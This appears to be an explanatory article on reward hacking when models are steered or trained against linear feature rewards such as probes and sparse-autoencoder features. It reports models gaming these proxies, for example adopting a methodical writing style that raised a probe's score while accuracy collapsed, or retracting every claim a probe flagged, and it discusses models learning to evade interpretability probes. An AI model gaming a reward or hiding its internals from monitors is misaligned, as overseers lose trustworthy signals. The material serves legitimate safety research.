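# Reward hacking in steered generation: what happens when outputs are optimised against a linear reward built from features

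## What a linear feature reward is and how outputs are steered with it

Language models and image generators can produce a great many outputs for the same request, and most of them are not what the person asking had in mind. A developer who wants true answers, or pictures that people enjoy looking at, can score the outputs and push the model towards the high-scoring ones. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum. A procedure turns each output x into a list of numbers, φ(x), where every number measures one property of the output or of the model's internal state. These numbers are the features. A second list, w, gives each feature a weight:

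r(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

A linear feature reward is a score computed as a weighted sum of features. Steered generation means producing outputs while pushing that score up, by any method. The score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, and a model is reward hacking when it gets a high score in a way that fails the developer's purpose.

A small example with invented numbers: someone asks in what year the Titanic sank, and a model drafts two replies. Reply A gives the right year, 1912, in a flat sentence. Reply B gives 1913 and sounds very sure of it. Let φ₁ track factual accuracy and φ₂ a confident tone, and suppose that past ratings yielded the weights w = (2, 1), because raters rewarded accuracy and, half as much, confidence. If A has the features (0.9, 0.2) and B has (0.4, 1.5), then

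r(A) = 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.0

r(B) = 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 1.5 = 2.3

and the wrong reply wins. The weights may well have been a fair summary of the ratings. B wins because it has an unusual amount of something that normally accompanies good answers.

### Where the features come from

The most direct source of features is the model itself. At every layer, a language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, often thousands of numbers long, called its activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a concept from those vectors. Here φ(x) is the activation vector and w holds the probe's learned weights. Probes need little data. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a linear probe graded answers to science questions from the last-token activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its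 macro-F1 (an accuracy measure that counts each class equally) was 0.805 after training on 100 questions and 0.834 after 1,000. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a small model had solved an arithmetic puzzle. Given one correct and one incorrect solution to puzzles outside its training set, the probe scored the correct one higher about 98% of the time.

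Raw activations are hard to interpret because a single coordinate usually mixes several concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features, many of which are interpretable and only a few of which are active at once. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compute a reward from these features by multiplying each one's activation by a learned weight and adding the results. Their autoencoder has sixteen times as many features as the activation vector has coordinates, and only about 0.3% of them are active for any one text. One feature responds to calculations and programming and has a weight of about +0.0008, and another responds to ethical considerations. Developers can change a feature's weight by hand if they dislike what it contributes, and texts in which that feature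 is inactive keep their scores.

For images, φ(x) is usually an embedding, the vector a pretrained network assigns to a whole image, and w is a linear layer fitted to human ratings. Some widely used aesthetic scorers work this way.

Ordinary reward models also belong on the list, though people seldom describe them as probes. They are language models trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Zhang and colleagues explain that the developer replaces the model's output layer with a value head, which projects the final-layer activations to a single number. That projection is linear, so the reward model is in effect a probe on its own last layer. Training a reward model changes the activations as well as the weights, whereas training a probe leaves the activations unchanged. Reward models are trained with the Bradley–Terry rule, under which the probability that people prefer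 B to A is σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For the two Titanic replies, this gives σ(0.3), or about a 57% chance that people prefer the wrong one. Because both kinds of reward are linear in the activations, the larger literature on over-optimising ordinary reward models is a reasonable first guide to what happens with probes.

Some rewards are only nearly linear. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives each token a linear score and then averages the scores with learned gates. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes with an attention step, so each token's weight depends on the context. Both rewards are small read-outs of features that a model already has.

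### Three ways to apply pressure

The mildest way to steer outputs with the reward is best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. Selection doesn't change the model, so it can only return something the model might have written anyway. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that extra samples bring diminishing returns. Guo and colleagues used their reward to choose among Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to competition mathematics problems, and accuracy rose from 47.2% with one sample to 55.4% with 4, 59.4% with 16 and 62.6% with 64.

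A developer can also intervene during generation, by changing the model's activations or, in an image generator, its latents (the internal vectors from which it builds the picture). The usual tool is a steering vector, a fixed direction d that the developer adds to the activations h at some layer, with a strength α, giving h + αd. Take the case where the features are the activations themselves and d is the reward's own weight vector w. Then

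w·(h + αw) = w·h + α(w·w) = w·h + α|w|²

and the score rises by exactly α|w|², whatever h was. With the Titanic weights |w|² is 5, so a step of α = 0.1 moves reply A's features from (0.9, 0.2) to (1.1, 0.3) and its score from 2.0 to 2.5. The gradient of w·h with respect to h is simply w, which means that no other step of the same length raises the score more. Adding this steering vector is one step of gradient ascent on a linear reward.

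This also covers many steering vectors that don't come from a probe. *Difference-in-means*, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes as a widely used recipe, takes the average activation over prompts that show a concept and subtracts the average over prompts that do not. An appendix to *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) models the activations with and without the concept as two round Gaussian clouds of the same width, centred on μ₊ and μ₋. The log of the ratio of their densities at h is then a linear function of h, and its gradient is μ₊ − μ₋, the difference in means. For a logistic probe with weights θ, the same calculation gives θ. In both cases the developer is increasing a linear reward, even if nobody wrote one down.

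The guarantee covers only the reading at that layer. The effect on the text depends on all the later, nonlinear layers. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model, steering at strength α multiplies the probability of each token z by exactly exp(αM(z)) before renormalising, where M(z) measures how much more the concept's prompts favour that token than the contrasting prompts do. For a token with M(z) = 1, this factor is about 7 at α = 2 and about 55 at α = 4. Equal increases in strength therefore have very unequal effects, and at high strength a few tokens take up nearly all the probability.

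Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The model writes responses, the reward scores them, an update makes the high-scoring responses more probable, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give the usual objective:

maximise E[r(x)] − β · KL(steered model ‖ base model)

The base model is the model before steering, the KL term measures how far the outputs have moved from it, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Any of the scores above can serve as r. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a training loop whose judge is a linear last-token probe, fitted to 450 responses with another 50 for development. The probe is very small for something that guides a language model's training, and much of its appeal is how few resources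 it needs.

### Plug and Play Language Models

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) gives an early and clear example of steering with a linear score. The method was designed to control the topic or sentiment of text from GPT-2, a 345-million-parameter language model, without retraining it. For sentiment, it used a single-layer classifier with roughly a thousand parameters per attribute, trained on the average of the model's embeddings over a passage. The paper called this classifier an attribute model. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) later described its output as a reward signal, which is how it functions.

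The method generates text one token at a time. For each token, GPT-2 runs a forward pass, and the classifier estimates how likely the passage is to have the desired attribute. A backward pass then computes how to change the cached keys and values (the stored record of the text so far, which later tokens attend to) to raise that likelihood. The method shifts them in that direction, usually 3 to 10 times, then recomputes the distribution over the next token and samples from it. Because the gradient passes through the network's nonlinear layers, it differs from step to step, unlike a fixed steering vector.

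Dathathri and colleagues warned that this procedure, used alone, soon yields "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", because the text drifts into regions to which the language model gives low probability. To limit the drift, they added a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, that pulls the steered next-token distribution towards GPT-2's own. They also sampled each token from a blend of the two distributions, proportional to p̃^γ · p^(1−γ), where p̃ is the steered probability, p is the original one and γ lies between 0.8 and 0.95. The blend restrains steering only slightly. At γ = 0.9, a token that steering has lifted from one in a million to one in two loses about three-quarters of its weight before renormalisation, so it can still easily be sampled.

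They also used the classifier a second way, to rank several finished samples and keep the best, after discarding repetitive ones. Human annotators judged all four combinations. (The topic scores come from a simpler attribute model, a list of topic words.)

| Method | On topic | Right sentiment | Fluency in the sentiment test (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 11.1% | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 41.5% | 3.65 |
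| Changed activations only | 46.9% | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Ranking helped a lot with sentiment but little with topic. Dathathri and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-2 writes a negative sentence fairly often by chance, so there is usually one to pick. Changing the activations can produce text that the model rarely writes unprompted. It also lowered fluency on the sentiment task by three-quarters of a point, with both restraining terms switched on, and ranking recovered only part of that loss.

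Few people would now run several backward passes for every token. *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) lists some later methods, including GeDi, which guides a large model with small class-conditional ones, and prefix-tuning, which trains continuous parameters placed in front of the text. Fixed steering vectors then reduced the added computation during generation to one addition per layer. On the benchmark introduced in *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025), simple baselines steered better than SAE features, which had seemed a natural source of cleaner directions. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly reversed this result by selecting and labelling the features with supervision, which brought SAE steering close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. How well SAE steering works seems to depend heavily on which features are chosen.

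Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) also use gradient steps in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*. They encode a model's attention queries with SAEs, compute the average feature vector (a prototype) for each target behaviour, and move the current features by gradient ascent until they are nearer to the target's prototype. With only two prototypes, c₁ for the target and c₂ for the other behaviour, the log-odds of the target are 2(c₁ − c₂)·z plus a constant, where z is the current feature vector. This is again a linear reward, and its weights are proportional to a difference of means. They chose the queries because equally strong changes to the residual stream, the model's main channel between layers, disturbed later activations ten to a hundred times as much.

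Stronger steering methods still have side effects. In the experiments of *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, several methods fitted to raise truthfulness on one benchmark also lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics. The paper addresses this with a gate that weakens the steering on prompts unlike those used for fitting.

### Proxy, goal and over-optimisation

In all of these methods, the proxy reward is the score that the method optimises, and the intended goal is what the designer wants from the output. Designers can't optimise the intended goal directly because they can't observe it directly. Researchers approximate it with a verifier (a program that checks exactly whether an output is correct) where the task allows one, and otherwise with human judges or a held-out scorer (a quality measure not used in the optimisation).

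These measures can disagree badly. Dathathri and colleagues compared their method, Plug and Play, with a GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned by reinforcement learning to write positive text. A separate sentiment classifier rated 77.8% of the fine-tuned model's samples as positive. In side-by-side comparisons, human annotators credited it with the right sentiment 13.3% of the time, against 84.4% for Plug and Play. The classifier was not the reward in that model's training, so the disagreement doesn't prove reward hacking, but anyone relying on the classifier alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

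KL divergence measures how far steering has moved the outputs. For a steered model p and a base model q, it is the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over the steered model's outputs, in units called nats. Suppose the base model ends half its replies cheerfully and the steered model 90% of them. Counting only that choice, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats; at 100% cheerful it would be 0.69. The divergence doesn't depend on whether the replies got better or worse. Lambert points out in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online book on learning from human feedback, that reinforcement learning typically moves the outputs much further by this measure than best-of-n does.

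Over-optimisation means pushing the proxy reward past the point where the intended goal stops improving and starts to fall. Guo and colleagues' comparisons include an example, although they were not studying over-optimisation. They used Math-Shepherd-7B, a conventional reward model, to choose among Llama-3.2-3B's answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 53.0% with one sample to 54.8% with 4, then fell to 49.8% with 16 and 43.4% with 64, even though the average score of the chosen answer can only go up with more samples. When Ministral-8B wrote the answers, accuracy with the same reward model rose from 79.6% to 86.8% at 16 samples and was still 86.8% at 64, so where the fall begins (if it does) depends on the generator as well as the reward.

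Over-optimisation differs from overfitting. A probe overfits when it learns the quirks of its training examples and then does badly on new examples of the same kind, which a held-out test set can reveal. A reward that passes that test can still be over-optimised, because steering produces outputs unlike those it was tested on. The probe that Yeung and Ramaswamy trained ranked unseen solutions almost perfectly, but reinforcement learning against it made the model worse at the puzzles.

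Prasad and colleagues argue that feature rewards can be a training target, with safeguards such as computing the features on a frozen copy of the base model. Yeung and Ramaswamy argue that a probe is best used to read and select outputs, and that results get worse the more directly training optimises for the probe's score.

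## The case for optimising feature rewards with safeguards

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as with mathematics or code that comes with tests. Much of what people want from a model is harder to check. Verifying a claim about an actress's parents, for example, requires searching the web and weighing the results, and a long answer can contain dozens of such claims. Prasad and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, argue that the model often already represents the information needed to judge its answers. Predicting text well requires keeping track of properties that aren't explicit in it, including whether a statement is true, so the activations should contain features for them. Earlier research found such features even in models that answer badly when asked the same question directly. A developer can therefore pay for expensive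 labels once, train a probe to reproduce them, and use the probe as the reward from then on.

Proponents also argue that a large reward model has the capacity to fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which fail badly on outputs unlike the labelled ones. A small readout of existing features can fit the labels in fewer ways. It also takes little enough compute to score every sample, and it gives a graded score where a test would give only pass or fail. Developers can also see which tokens or features produced a score. The capacity argument is plausible but incomplete, because limiting what the reward can learn from its labels does not limit the outputs that a model in training can find.

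### Teaching Gemma to correct itself

The test case was hallucination, meaning false or unsupported claims that a model presents as fact. Prasad and colleagues used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the claims in Gemma's answers and checked them by web search. An average answer contained about 65 claims, of which 15 were unsupported.

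The system uses one probe to locate the claims in an answer and a second to estimate whether each is a hallucination. When that estimate reaches 0.7, Gemma decides in a separate context whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim, then writes a short continuation that carries out the decision. A third probe grades corrections, and a fourth grades retractions. In one example, Gemma had credited Babe Ruth with twelve World Series titles, some as a coach, and the trained model corrected this to seven, all as a player.

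| Probe | What it estimates | Form | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | Four-layer transformer | 0.88 |
| Classification | Whether a claim is a hallucination | Attention probe, 16 heads | 0.94 |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixed the error | Attention probe, 32 heads | 0.88 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdrew the right thing | Attention probe, 8 heads | 0.88 |

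(The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.)

Only the correction and retraction probes supply the reward, and neither is purely linear. For one attention head, the score for an outcome such as "fixed" is

score = Σₜ aₜ (u·hₜ)

where hₜ is the activation vector at token t, rescaled to a standard size, and u is a fixed vector of learned weights. So u·hₜ is an ordinary linear probe reading at each token. The aₜ are attention weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much each token counts. If they were constant, the whole score would be linear in the rescaled activations. In fact the probe computes them from the activations, so a text can score higher either because its tokens read better or because the attention shifts to the tokens that read best. The probe adds up its heads, converts the totals for the possible outcomes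 (five for corrections, three for retractions) into probabilities, and returns the probability of success.

These probes are small compared with Gemma, but the correction probe still has roughly 8 million weights, given that Gemma's activation vectors are 3,840 numbers long. The results are good evidence about rewards read from a model's features, but weaker evidence about a linear reward with a single weight vector w.

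### The safeguards

The most important safeguard is that, during training, the probes read the activations that a text produces in a permanently frozen copy of the original Gemma. If they read activations from the model being trained, it could learn to change those activations while writing the same false sentences. Prasad and colleagues point out that no gradient passes through the probes either, so training can raise the score only by changing which tokens the model writes. The only remaining way to cheat is to write text that produces misleading activations in the frozen copy.

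Written judgements make reward hacking harder. The frozen Gemma also reads each continuation and judges whether it is legible, does what it announced, and is specific enough to be useful. Roughly, the reward is the probe's score multiplied by these judgements. An illegible continuation gets −0.2 and a vague one gets 0, whatever its probe score. Prasad and colleagues also clip the probe's score to between 0.1 and 0.95. They did this to reduce noise, but it also means a model gains nothing by raising the score from 0.95 to 0.999.

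The last safeguard holds the mix of corrections and retractions near 60:40. A retraction only has to name the doubtful claim and withdraw it, so it is much easier than a correction, which must also supply the truth. Without a constraint the model could collect most of the reward by retracting everything. The training loop therefore keeps a penalty λ, which starts at zero and changes after every step:

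λ ← λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

reward for a retraction = 0.65 × (p − λ)

Here p is the retraction probe's score, and the clipping applies to p − λ. When λ is 0, a retraction that the probe scores at 0.8 earns 0.52. If 60% of the continuations are retractions, λ grows by 0.04 per step. Once λ reaches 0.2, the same retraction earns 0.39.

The training record suggests that the constraint was needed. Before training, Gemma correctly retracted about 13% of the false claims that the probes had caught and fixed 4%. After 60 steps it retracted 50% but fixed under 3%, so it had become worse at fixing claims, which is the harder and more valuable skill. By step 96 it retracted 21% and fixed 10%. Both rates were higher when training ended at step 360.

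The training loop also applied a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02, but this penalty constrained the model only loosely. Every 192 steps the loop replaced the reference model with the current model, so in the second half of training the penalty measured distance from a model that training had already changed.

### What the training achieved

On 999 held-out questions, hallucinations fell by 58% when the system drew 32 continuations for each flagged claim and kept the best. This figure combines three effects:

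- Ten points came from the trained model itself, which made 15.8 false claims per answer where the original had made 17.5.
- Another 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it. After reading its own corrections, the model made fewer false claims in the rest of the answer.
- The remaining 13 came from the false claims that the model directly corrected or retracted, less the true ones it wrongly disowned.

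Without the probes, the trained model would achieve only ten points of the total reduction. The untrained Gemma, with the same probes and inserted corrections, already achieved a 31% reduction, so training on the feature reward accounts for a little under half of the total. Choosing among 32 samples adds only a point or two.

The detailed results bear more directly on whether to optimise a feature reward or only select with it. They give the share of correctly flagged false claims that the model then handled well, as graded by Gemini and averaged here over three runs.

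| Model and selection method | Fixed | Correctly retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one sample | 4.2% | 12.9% |
| Untrained, best of 256 by Gemma's own written ratings | 5.8% | 16.0% |
| Untrained, best of 256 by the probes | 14.0% | 20.4% |
| Trained, one sample | 16.5% | 35.7% |
| Trained, best of 32 by the probes | 22.9% | 32.4% |

Selecting by the probes' scores raised the untrained model's success rate from 17% to 34%, and the rate did not decline with up to 256 samples. Selecting from the same continuations by Gemma's written ratings raised it to only 22%, which supports the claim that the activations contain a better judgement than the model gives when asked. In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues trained a model on such written ratings, and it hallucinated more.

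Training on the probes' scores then did better than selecting with them, with one sample from the trained model succeeding 52% of the time. This is probably the best evidence for optimising a feature reward. Most of the advantage came from retractions, though, which Gemini graded fairly generously. In one case, the model had written that European regulators blocked a merger of Siemens and Alstom in 2005, when they did so in 2019. In its retraction, the model wrote that it was not aware of such a case in 2005 and advised the reader to check, which Gemini counted as a success. For outright fixes, the trained model's 16.5% is only slightly better than the 14.0% that selection achieved without training.

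The probes were also cheap to run. Scoring the first 300 steps took 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs and cost about $3,818. Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,064 for the same 9.8 million continuations, or about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data, which involved checking 5 million claims twice in batches of ten and grading some 660,000 continuations. At the same price per request, that comes to roughly $58,000. With labels included, the probes are five or six times cheaper than Gemini for the first training run, and the saving approaches ninety-fold only if developers reuse the probes many times.

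### Did the model hack the reward?

A model can reduce its false claims by making fewer claims overall. Prasad and colleagues checked for this and found 63.4 claims per answer after training, compared with 63.6 before. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1. They also showed Gemini unlabelled pairs of answers, and it chose the trained model's in 50.9% of cases, so the answers had not become noticeably worse in other ways. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

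Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations. Selection by these readings worked as well as selection by the frozen copy's readings. It should have worked less well if training had disturbed the features that the probes read. They conclude that changing the model's behaviour was easier than changing its representations.

Gemini did nearly all the grading in these checks, which weakens them. It labelled the probes' training examples and then evaluated the trained model with the same prompts and tools. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of plausible but wrong correction, the probes will have learned to reward it and the evaluation will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues examined more than 500 random examples by hand, which would probably expose a large bias but could easily miss a small one. A held-out scorer from another developer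 would have been more convincing.

One result does look like reward hacking, although the paper doesn't describe it in those terms. The classification probe sometimes flags a true claim, about once per answer. Before training, Gemma stood by such claims 37% of the time. Afterwards it almost never did. The reward rules give credit for good corrections and good retractions but none for standing by a claim, so the model learned to correct or retract whatever the probe flagged. The harm is small because this affects only one claim in sixty, and the 58% figure already allows for it.

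A rarer failure appeared in about 3% of answers with inserted corrections. For example, when asked about the Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected a detail and later wrongly wrote that it knew of no such case. It then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had said for the rest of the answer. Prasad and colleagues attribute this failure to never having trained the model on answers with inserted corrections, and they expect such training to remove it.

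In their experiment, it was easier for the model to learn the behaviour than to fool the probe. The main uncertainty, which they acknowledge, is whether more optimisation would reverse this. A probe's accuracy also doesn't show in advance whether optimising it will work. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe was more accurate than these, but optimising it still backfired.

### Rewards built from sparse autoencoder features

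Unlike these probes, the SAE reward model of Zhang and colleagues is exactly linear in its features. They trained the autoencoder on the last token of each sentence, where they expected to find information about the sentence as a whole, then froze it and fitted the weights to about 80,000 human preference judgements. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, their 4.3-billion-parameter version scored 73.6, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and a conventional 7.5-billion-parameter reward model at 71.8. When they replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. A reward can evidently be linear in interpretable features without losing accuracy. (Their smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, below the conventional models, which were also larger.)

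The researchers also tested editing the reward by multiplying the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses by a constant. Rewards for safe answers to risky questions rose, while other rewards barely changed. With an ordinary reward model, a developer who finds a fault usually has to collect new data and retrain.

However, Zhang and colleagues tested their reward only as a scorer and did not train a model against it. Some of their examples suggest what might happen if someone did. The feature for ethical considerations has a large positive weight, but GPT-4o chose that label from texts that activate the feature, and one of those texts is a stock closing line inviting the user to ask further questions. The reward is computed only at the last token of a response, so a model in training might well learn that a polite ending raises the reward as much as ethical care does.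 Interpretable rewards have the advantage of making this problem visible. But a developer has to look for it among tens of thousands of features, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that the features match the concepts people care about.

A 2026 forum report describes a developer who used such features to train Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. From an SAE with 40,960 features, the developer chose the ten that were most active in correct answers relative to wrong ones, and the ten with the opposite pattern. The feature reward was the sum of the first ten minus the sum of the second ten. It was given a weight of 0.1 and added to a reward for correct answers. Accuracy rose from 64% to 83%. The whole gain came in the last 168 training steps, because the learning rate was too low in the first 232.

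This run had no equally long counterpart trained on correctness alone, so not all 19 points can be attributed to the features. Three shorter runs are more informative. After 100 steps, accuracy was 74% with the correctness reward alone, 76% with the SAE features added, and 65% with a single direction in the raw activations used instead of the SAE features. Before training, the two feature rewards had correlated about equally well with correctness (0.54 and 0.51). The developer attributes the lower score to the raw direction also encoding difficulty, length and style, which training amplified along with correctness. If that is right, the choice of features matters more than a reward's measured accuracy. But each run was tested on only 100 questions, so a score near 70% has a standard error of almost five points. The two-point gain could easily be noise, and the eleven-point gap between the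 two feature rewards is suggestive at best. Accuracy on harder mathematics stayed near its starting level.

Others have since adopted the approach. *SAEPO* (2026) uses SAE features to assign credit for a good result to individual tokens. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) rewards a protein sequence model for the fraction of a chosen set of features that its output activates. The features come from a frozen autoencoder on a frozen copy of the base model, and a KL penalty and a penalty for the wrong length constrain the training. Prasad and colleagues took much the same precautions.

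### Should anyone train on a model's internals?

Some safety researchers object to optimising feature rewards at all because they hope to use interpretability as a test set, examining a finished model's activations for deception or other hidden faults. If developers train on those same readings, a model may learn to produce activations that look normal while it still misbehaves, and the test would then miss the misbehaviour. Some call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

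Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, accepts that naive versions fail in this way. If the data favours learning a concept and the developer keeps deleting one direction that represents it, the model will learn to represent it another way. McGrath's principle is to avoid fighting gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, and instead to make an acceptable alternative easier to learn. His example is the hallucination experiment, where the probes ran on a frozen copy of the model, so writing better corrections was an easier way to earn reward than fooling the probes.

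McGrath proposes addressing the test-set worry by using different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as probes and SAEs, while a test before release can use slower and more thorough methods, including AI agents that investigate a model's internals. He concedes that the tools may share assumptions, in which case they might fail in the same cases, and that all such solutions are still hypothetical.

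Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes a more modest argument in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. All training optimises some proxy for what people want. Developers already use proxies based on a model's behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to forbid ones based on its internals. Some goals may be easier to specify using internals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason rather than only because the model believes someone is watching. Like McGrath, he thinks a safeguard can be breakable, as long as breaking it is harder than learning the desired behaviour.

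He regards some versions as safer than others. Retraining the probe every hundred steps or so would probably make the reward more effective, but he worries that it would eventually produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, developers can probably still train a new one afterwards to read the model.

In the comments on the post, one critic argued that the burden of proof will fall on the wrong side. Companies will adopt a technique that seems to cure reward hacking unless somebody shows that it hides the problem, and by then there may be no untouched detector left to show it with. Another commenter suspected that reinforcement learning might be worse than passing gradients through a probe, since a model that learns to evade one probe by changing its thinking could evade others too. But the same commenter noted that developers have trained for years against ordinary reward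 models, which are effectively probes, without obviously ruining interpretability. This is some reassurance about models' internals, though researchers have most often seen over-optimisation with those same reward models. Nanda answered that these are empirical questions. He lists as open the question of how much harder a probe is to break when no gradients pass through it, and the results of Prasad and colleagues depend heavily on the answer.

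## The case for reading feature rewards without optimising them

Researchers who want to keep feature rewards out of training mostly agree that the features are informative, but they object that a feature can predict success without contributing to it. A probe fitted to past outputs learns whatever correlated with success in them, which can include habits of style that don't affect whether an output is right. As long as the model stays the same, those habits keep occurring alongside success and the probe stays accurate. Once training rewards the probe's score, the model can develop the habits without the success. On this view, a probe can be excellent for evaluating finished outputs and still be a bad training target. Yeung and Ramaswamy call decoding a signal and optimising for it "fundamentally different problems". They would use a probe to choose among outputs, or at most to adjust a reward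 that comes from a verifier.

SAE features can have the same weakness. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, collected 1,000 reasoning texts that had earned high rewards in reinforcement learning and 1,000 that had earned low ones. They trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts, and a small subset of its 16,384 features separated the two groups. These features mostly tracked whether the solution was complete, though a developer might easily have taken them for features of good reasoning. Of the high-reward texts, 99% put a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only the words of the text reached an AUC of 0.75 on held-out examples. Nagilla and colleagues didn't train a model on these features, but a model trained that way could probably earn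 a good part of the reward by boxing an answer, right or wrong.

There is also the wider worry, which Nanda takes seriously, that training on an interpretability tool can degrade the tool.

### Selecting answers with a probe

Yeung and Ramaswamy tested both uses of a probe on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must write an equation that uses each of three or four whole numbers exactly once and equals a target. A verifier awards 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a wrong one that it can parse, and 0 if it finds nothing to parse. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters and first learned from worked examples. Then 100 steps of reinforcement learning on the verifier's score raised its accuracy from 29% to 55%.

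The probe is a logistic regression on the layer 16 activations at the token that closes the model's reasoning, just before it writes an answer. Its AUC was 0.982 on 406 held-out puzzles. The same kind of probe had reached 0.912 before the reinforcement learning, so training on the verifier had made correctness easier to read from the activations. A probe at random points in the reasoning did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.562.

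Choosing the solution with the highest probe score out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%, a gain of 12.1 points. Drawing solutions only until one scored at least 0.95 did just as well and needed 6.3 samples on average. Probe scores could also be used to decide when the model should not answer. When it answered only the puzzles with high scores, about half of them, it was right 98% of the time. In a model three times as large, best-of-16 selection gained 8.6 points.

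These results agree with those of Guo and colleagues, who also used their reward only to select outputs. Their reward has about 270,000 weights for Llama-3.1-8B, while the strongest conventional reward model in their competition mathematics comparison has 7.5 billion parameters. Averaged over three generators and three sample sizes, selecting with the small reward gave 57.5% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for the large one.

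Yeung and Ramaswamy then asked whether the probe's direction influences the answer. They used the probe's weights as a steering vector at the point where the probe reads the activations, and compared this with steering by a random vector of the same length. Accuracy ranged from 7 points lower to 2 points higher than with the random vector, depending on the steering strength, with no clear pattern. The test used only 97 partly written solutions, so it could have missed an effect of several points. Still, this is the result we would expect if the critics are right. The activations along this direction indicate whether the answer will be correct, but pushing them in the favourable direction doesn't make it correct.

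### Training on the same probe

In the next experiment, the model's only reward was the probe's estimate of the chance of success. Run A started from the model already trained on the verifier, and Run B from the earlier model, trained only on worked examples. Each run lasted 100 steps. The verifier's scores were logged but didn't affect training.

| Measure | Run A, start to end | Run B, start to end |
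|---|---|---|
| Mean probe score (the reward) | 0.45 to 0.99 | 0.47 to 0.99 |
| Mean verifier score in the training log | 0.57 to 0.32 | 0.30 to 0.17 |
| First answer fully correct, in a later test | 55.0% to 23.6% | 29.0% to 7.3% |

The two accuracy measures differ because the log seems to include the 0.1 credit for wrong answers that the verifier can parse. At the end of run B, 7.7% of responses finished with a fully correct answer. If all the others were wrong but parseable, the mean score would be 0.077 + 0.923 × 0.1, or about 0.17, which matches the log. The 25-point fall that Yeung and Ramaswamy report for run A is in the logged score, while the share of first answers that were fully correct fell by 31 points.

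Over the first 30 steps of run A, the probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.55 and the verifier score fell from 0.57 to 0.53, a drop that could have been mistaken for noise. By step 60, the probe score was 0.95 and the verifier score was 0.39. The scores diverged faster in run B, where the probe score had reached 0.86 and the verifier score had fallen to 0.19 by step 20. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought both runs were going very well.

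Run B is the stronger evidence against training on probes. With the same settings, 100 steps of training on the verifier's score took the same starting model from 29% to 55%, so it could have become much better at arithmetic. In Run B, it instead learned something else that increased the reward faster.

### How the model earned the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy noticed that the probe-trained models wrote in a very methodical style. To measure this, they counted seven markers in each response's reasoning: "let me", "step by step", "therefore", "the answer is", phrases that claim the solution is verified, numbered steps, and sequencing words such as "next". They did this for 8,000 responses from the verifier-trained model and 8,000 from the final model of run B. Both models started from the same point and trained for the same number of steps, so the main difference between them is the reward.

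| | Trained on the verifier | Trained on the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last answer fully correct | 60.7% | 7.7% |
| Mean number of markers, out of 7 | 2.00 | 4.32 |
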